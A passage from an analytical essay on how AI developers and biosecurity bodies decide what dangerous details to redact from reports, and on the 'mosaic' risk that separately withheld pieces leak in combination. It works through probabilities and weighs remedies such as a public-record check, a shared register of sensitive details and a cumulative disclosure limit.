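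Under STREAM, a checklist that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, a developer omits sensitive details from its public report, gives them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and prints a statement from that party. The developer uses its "best judgment" about what to omit, and none of the checklist's criteria concerns what other developers have published. If several developers chose the same institute, though, its staff would see all the omitted details and could notice when two of them fit together.

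RAND has the most elaborate procedure. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes two forms for RAND's biosecurity researchers. A team completes the first before managers approve a project and the second within eight weeks of starting, then repeats both before publishing. Managers can consult a board that includes outside experts, but "all decisions remain internal to the Center".

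The second form has 16 questions (2.1 to 2.16). The team describes how novel and accessible the information is, which requires it to consider what is already available. It then scores the likelihood of harm in questions 2.7 to 2.10 and considers how people might prevent, detect or trace misuse in the remaining six. The paper's description of the form includes no instruction to look for other publications that the new result would complete.

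The scoring could also miss a gradual build-up. Teams rate likelihood from 1 to 5, then combine the average with a score for consequences. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that one rating can cover both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance. They worry that this may exaggerate remote threats, but it can also conceal growing ones. Suppose two reports each multiply an attacker's chance of success by ten, from 0.01% to 0.1% and then to 1%. Reviewers could give both reports the lowest rating even though the chance has risen a hundredfold. Atanda and colleagues recommend direct calculations for unlikely but grave events, which would reveal the rise if reviewers remembered the original chance.

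SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI developers, lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI publish summaries of their model reports and may remove material that would weaken safety measures or reveal commercial secrets. Neither clause mentions other developers' publications. SB 53's "public safety" exception is broad enough for a developer to make a mosaic argument, as federal agencies did in the secrecy cases, without showing that any particular pieces of information combine.

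| Rules | Who chooses what to omit | Who else sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The developer | Trusted networks, or only people who can reduce the risk |
| STREAM | The developer | An independent third party |
| RAND | Its own managers | Selected readers who need to know |
| SB 53 | The developer | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep the full text for five years |
| EU Code | The developer | The EU's AI Office, which receives the full reports |

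### A question from 2007

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that others could misuse. Its *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential*, which the board took from a June 2007 framework, includes a question that the newer rules lack: "Does the information need to be combined with other information to pose a threat?" If it does, researchers should ask whether the other information is already available.

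The board put this question in its list for people assessing a research project. Its separate list for people about to publish includes a question about how novel the information is, but not the one about combinations. The two questions can lead to opposite conclusions. Low novelty is reassuring, but a new fact is more hazardous when the other pieces are already public. A reviewer who asks only whether "this sort of thing" is already public may treat a large public literature as a reason to publish when it is a reason for caution.

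NSABB also wanted restrictions on scientific communication to be rare, and its questions apply only to the small share of research that raises serious concerns. Without a similar filter, a developer with a 232-page system card would have to ask whether the information on each page could be harmful when combined with other information.

### Five separate decisions

Suppose five developers have all learned the same dangerous detail, perhaps by running similar tests. Each decides independently whether to publish it, and each has a 90% chance of withholding it. The chance that all five withhold it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes it. If there were ten such details, the chance that all ten stayed unpublished would be about 0.5%. For even one detail to have a 90% chance of staying unpublished, each developer would need about a 98% chance of withholding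 it.

These figures assume that developers decide independently. Developers who follow the same guidance will often make the same choice, which moves the combined probability from 0.59 towards 0.9. Shared rules help somewhat even if nobody compares documents. But the AI field has many more than five publishers, since government institutes, contractors and universities also report on dangerous abilities. With ten publishers deciding independently, the combined probability falls to 0.35.

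The calculation applies only to facts that several organisations hold. A developer's test scores, its internal warnings and the results that would have changed its mind are usually known only to the developer and its testers, so one decision is enough to hide them. Separate redaction therefore hides information about a company's own conduct, which overseers need, more reliably than general facts about dangerous tasks, which attackers want. The leak may do less damage than the 41% suggests, because a capable attacker could probably also discover a fact that five companies found independently.

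The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of situation in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. They imagined a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each estimates the action's value with some error. If they all follow their own estimates, the most optimistic member will act whenever they think it worthwhile, even if the others rightly think it harmful. This can happen even when everyone is careful, and it becomes more likely as the group grows.

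They concluded that people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could, for example, defer to what a majority would choose. A developer who thinks a detail is safe to publish should therefore ask why four competitors who know it have kept quiet, because their silence is evidence that it isn't safe. But the developer can use that evidence only if it knows the competitors have the detail, and at present it usually can't find out. The competitors may also have kept quiet for commercial reasons, which would make their silence weaker evidence.

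### When the most cautious reviewer decides

Microsoft and Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order, wrote a report on weaknesses in the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They published it only after a long review of the risks. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of Twist said that the reviewers' opinions varied widely and reflected how much risk each was willing to tolerate. Those with the lowest tolerance "can tend to have outsized influence", he said, because information is removed from a publication until every reviewer is satisfied.

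This is one participant's account of one paper. His company had helped write the report, so he may have been more inclined than an outsider to think the cuts excessive. He also said such disputes are hard to settle because nobody could responsibly make the proteins in question to find out whether they were dangerous. Similar disagreements arise elsewhere in the field. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts, lists the balance between transparency and misuse among its main topics and areas of disagreement.

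Another speaker, Nick Sofroniew of the AI company EvolutionaryScale, described reviewers who had agreed fairly easily. His company had told them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones, and he thought this might explain the difference. The comparison is loose because they were judging whether to release a model, not how much of a paper to print, but it suggests that the most cautious reviewer's influence depends partly on the instructions all the reviewers receive.

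Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recognised that their problem also arises in reverse, when any one member of a group can block an action. The next table shows both versions for five judges who are each independently wrong 10% of the time.

| Who can decide | Chance that a harmful detail gets out | Chance that a harmless detail stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can publish | 41% | 0.001% |
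| Any one judge can block | 0.001% | 41% |
| A majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |

AI developers can withhold too much and publish too much at the same time. Cautious reviewers at each company may cut a harmless but useful passage from its system card, and no other company has the information to restore it. A harmful detail that four companies have cut may still appear in the fifth company's card. A majority vote would make both errors far less often, but five judges who share a mistaken belief about what attackers find difficult will all make the same mistake. Voting also spreads the detail further, because every judge has to see it.

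### Checking a draft against the public record

One remedy is to check a new document's marginal disclosure, meaning what it adds to everything already public. US federal agencies already have a similar duty under the OMB's data rules, and the NSABB suggested that biologists ask essentially the same question. Applying this check to system cards and incident reports is this reference's own extrapolation.

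A developer would begin with a harmful task that its staff had already analysed and list each piece of information the task requires. It would then search the public record for each piece and determine whether the draft repeats one that is already public, makes another easier to find, or supplies one that is missing. Starting from the task avoids checking the draft against every combination of existing documents, and with language models this kind of search takes little effort.

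If the check leads to a redaction, the developer should have to name the pieces, the missing link and the reader, like anyone else who makes a mosaic claim. It could give that explanation to the kind of third party that McCaslin and colleagues propose. Otherwise, developers could use "mosaic risk" as another excuse to hide embarrassing results.

A weakness of the check is that its result depends on when a developer publishes. Two developers who publish complementary pieces in the same week could both pass, because neither piece would be on the record when the other was checked. The check also puts most of the burden on whoever publishes last. The last piece adds far more to the chance of harm than the first, so a later publisher would have to withhold a piece no more important than one an early publisher could easily release.

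Information that passes the check once may still fail it later. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that knowledge of a weakness could spread more widely after the developer repairs it or after a set period, for example 12 months. By then, the other pieces may be public, or models may be able to work them out, as the open-weight model did with the browser fixes. Repeating the check at that point would be safer than releasing the information automatically.

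### A shared register of sensitive details

A register would let developers learn what others are withholding. Before publishing a detail, a developer would ask a trusted body whether anyone else had judged it sensitive and, if so, discuss it with that body. In the five-developer example, a single joint decision with a 90% chance of being right would raise the chance that the detail stays unpublished from 59% to 90%.

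This is also an extrapolation, but it draws on several existing proposals. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would have developers send some results of biological capability tests to government bodies only. Under STREAM, third parties would receive omitted details, and the EU's AI Office already receives full model reports from developers that sign the Code. Telling one developer that another has withheld the same information would reduce the leak, but none of these arrangements requires the recipient to do so.

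In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) call on Congress to create an independent board with common rules for new data that could train AI models to design dangerous pathogens, so that developers no longer make these judgements "in isolation". Scientists would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal. The proposal covers data, not reports about models, but delay would also be a problem for a register. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and few would consult a body that took months to answer. Atanda and colleagues cite a complaint that researchers rarely consulted NSABB on difficult experiments, although its founders had meant it to help with them.

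The obvious objection is that a register would put all the pieces of the mosaic in one place. Officials kept the Livermore physicists' reading list secret although every item on it was public, and the American rules on classification by compilation follow the same reasoning. A register would be worse than such a list because its contents would not be public. Suppose each of five developers holds a different part of a dangerous plan, and a thief has a 10% chance of breaking into any one of them. The chance of stealing all five parts is one in 100,000. If a register held all five and had only a 2% chance of a breach, the thief would be 2,000 times as likely to get the complete set. One expert RAND consulted also warned that information is very difficult to control after it is given to the government, even on a need-to-know basis.

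The body could store only categories, such as "ways of improving a model's performance on a certain kind of task", and answer questions without letting anyone read the list. Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a pattern, as the judges in *Halkin* saw, so the body would need to limit how many questions each developer could ask and watch for unusual combinations. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend applying both precautions to people who download pathogen data. However, the vaguer the categories are, the more often a developer will fail to recognise its own detail among them or will withhold something harmless that fits one.

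A register could also help companies hide bad news together. Suppose five developers know a fact that is embarrassing but harmless, and each would withhold it with probability 0.5. The public learns the fact with probability 0.97 if they decide independently, but only 0.5 if they decide jointly. Separate decisions make it hard to keep dangerous details secret, but they also make cover-ups difficult. If developers had been able to list Irregular's name as sensitive, for example, reporters might have taken much longer to connect the cases that involved it.

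Companies have concealed safety problems before. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drugmaker Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. A register should therefore accept only details that would help someone carry out an attack, and exclude accidents, missed warnings, contractors' names and disagreements about a model's safety. Developers should not control the body that applies this test. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a right of appeal for scientists, but it would help against cover-ups only if outsiders could use it too.

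Given the risks, the best case is for a narrow register, run by a body that already receives full reports, such as the AI Office. That body would privately warn a developer when a draft contains something that others have withheld. This would not create a new collection of sensitive information that could be stolen, but it would cover only developers that report to that body and submit drafts early enough to change them.

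### A limit on the total

A cumulative limit would cap how much sensitive information the public record may contain about a particular danger. No one can calculate such a cap the way the Census Bureau set its privacy budget, but people could set a rough one by judgement. For a task that needs four pieces of information, developers might agree to let no more than two become public. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a related use of quantity. The amount of data a laboratory collects would help determine how strictly it must protect the data, and each user could download only a limited amount in a given time. A cumulative limit on published reports is again this reference's extrapolation, and it is the weakest of the three remedies.

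The Census Bureau could keep to its budget because it controlled every table drawn from its records, but no AI developer controls what universities, journalists or competitors publish. If an academic paper released a third piece of the four, the public record would exceed the limit even though every developer had obeyed it, and nobody could take the information back from people who had read it. Developers would share one limit, so a company that published early could leave its competitors unable to report anything new about the same danger. A simple count would also give an easy piece the same weight as the hardest one, which matters most.

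The count of pieces already public would be more useful as a warning. When a third piece appears, somebody should alert the people who can make the fourth less useful, such as the staff who run a model's filters or the companies whose software needs repair. This does not require suppressing anything, and it works no matter who published the third piece.

### The cost to outside scrutiny

All three remedies could make reports vaguer and therefore harder to check. McCaslin and colleagues argue that when developers leave out their methods, outsiders cannot evaluate the claims or repeat the tests, and governments lack the evidence they need to avoid being too cautious or not cautious enough. Diggans also told the National Academies workshop that excessive caution can delay research on countermeasures.

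Much of what overseers want would be of little use to an attacker, even when combined with other public information. STREAM's criteria include the number of questions in a test, how often human graders agreed, and how much time the company allowed for interpreting the results before releasing the model. Oversight and security conflict mainly over a smaller group of details, such as the techniques testers used to bring out a model's abilities. The Frontier Model Forum puts these in its middle tier but reports that many experts would publish them. It suggests that developers could at least state how many hours they spent on this work.

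For those details, a third party's statement is a reasonable substitute, although readers have to trust its author. A government institute with a legal right to see the material would have less reason than METR's investigators had to worry that it might not be invited back after a critical report.

A marginal check can also justify publishing more. If a search shows that a detail is already public, withholding it inconveniences honest readers without protecting anyone. Under such a check, Google DeepMind would have had no security reason to omit the human experts' scores from its Gemini report.
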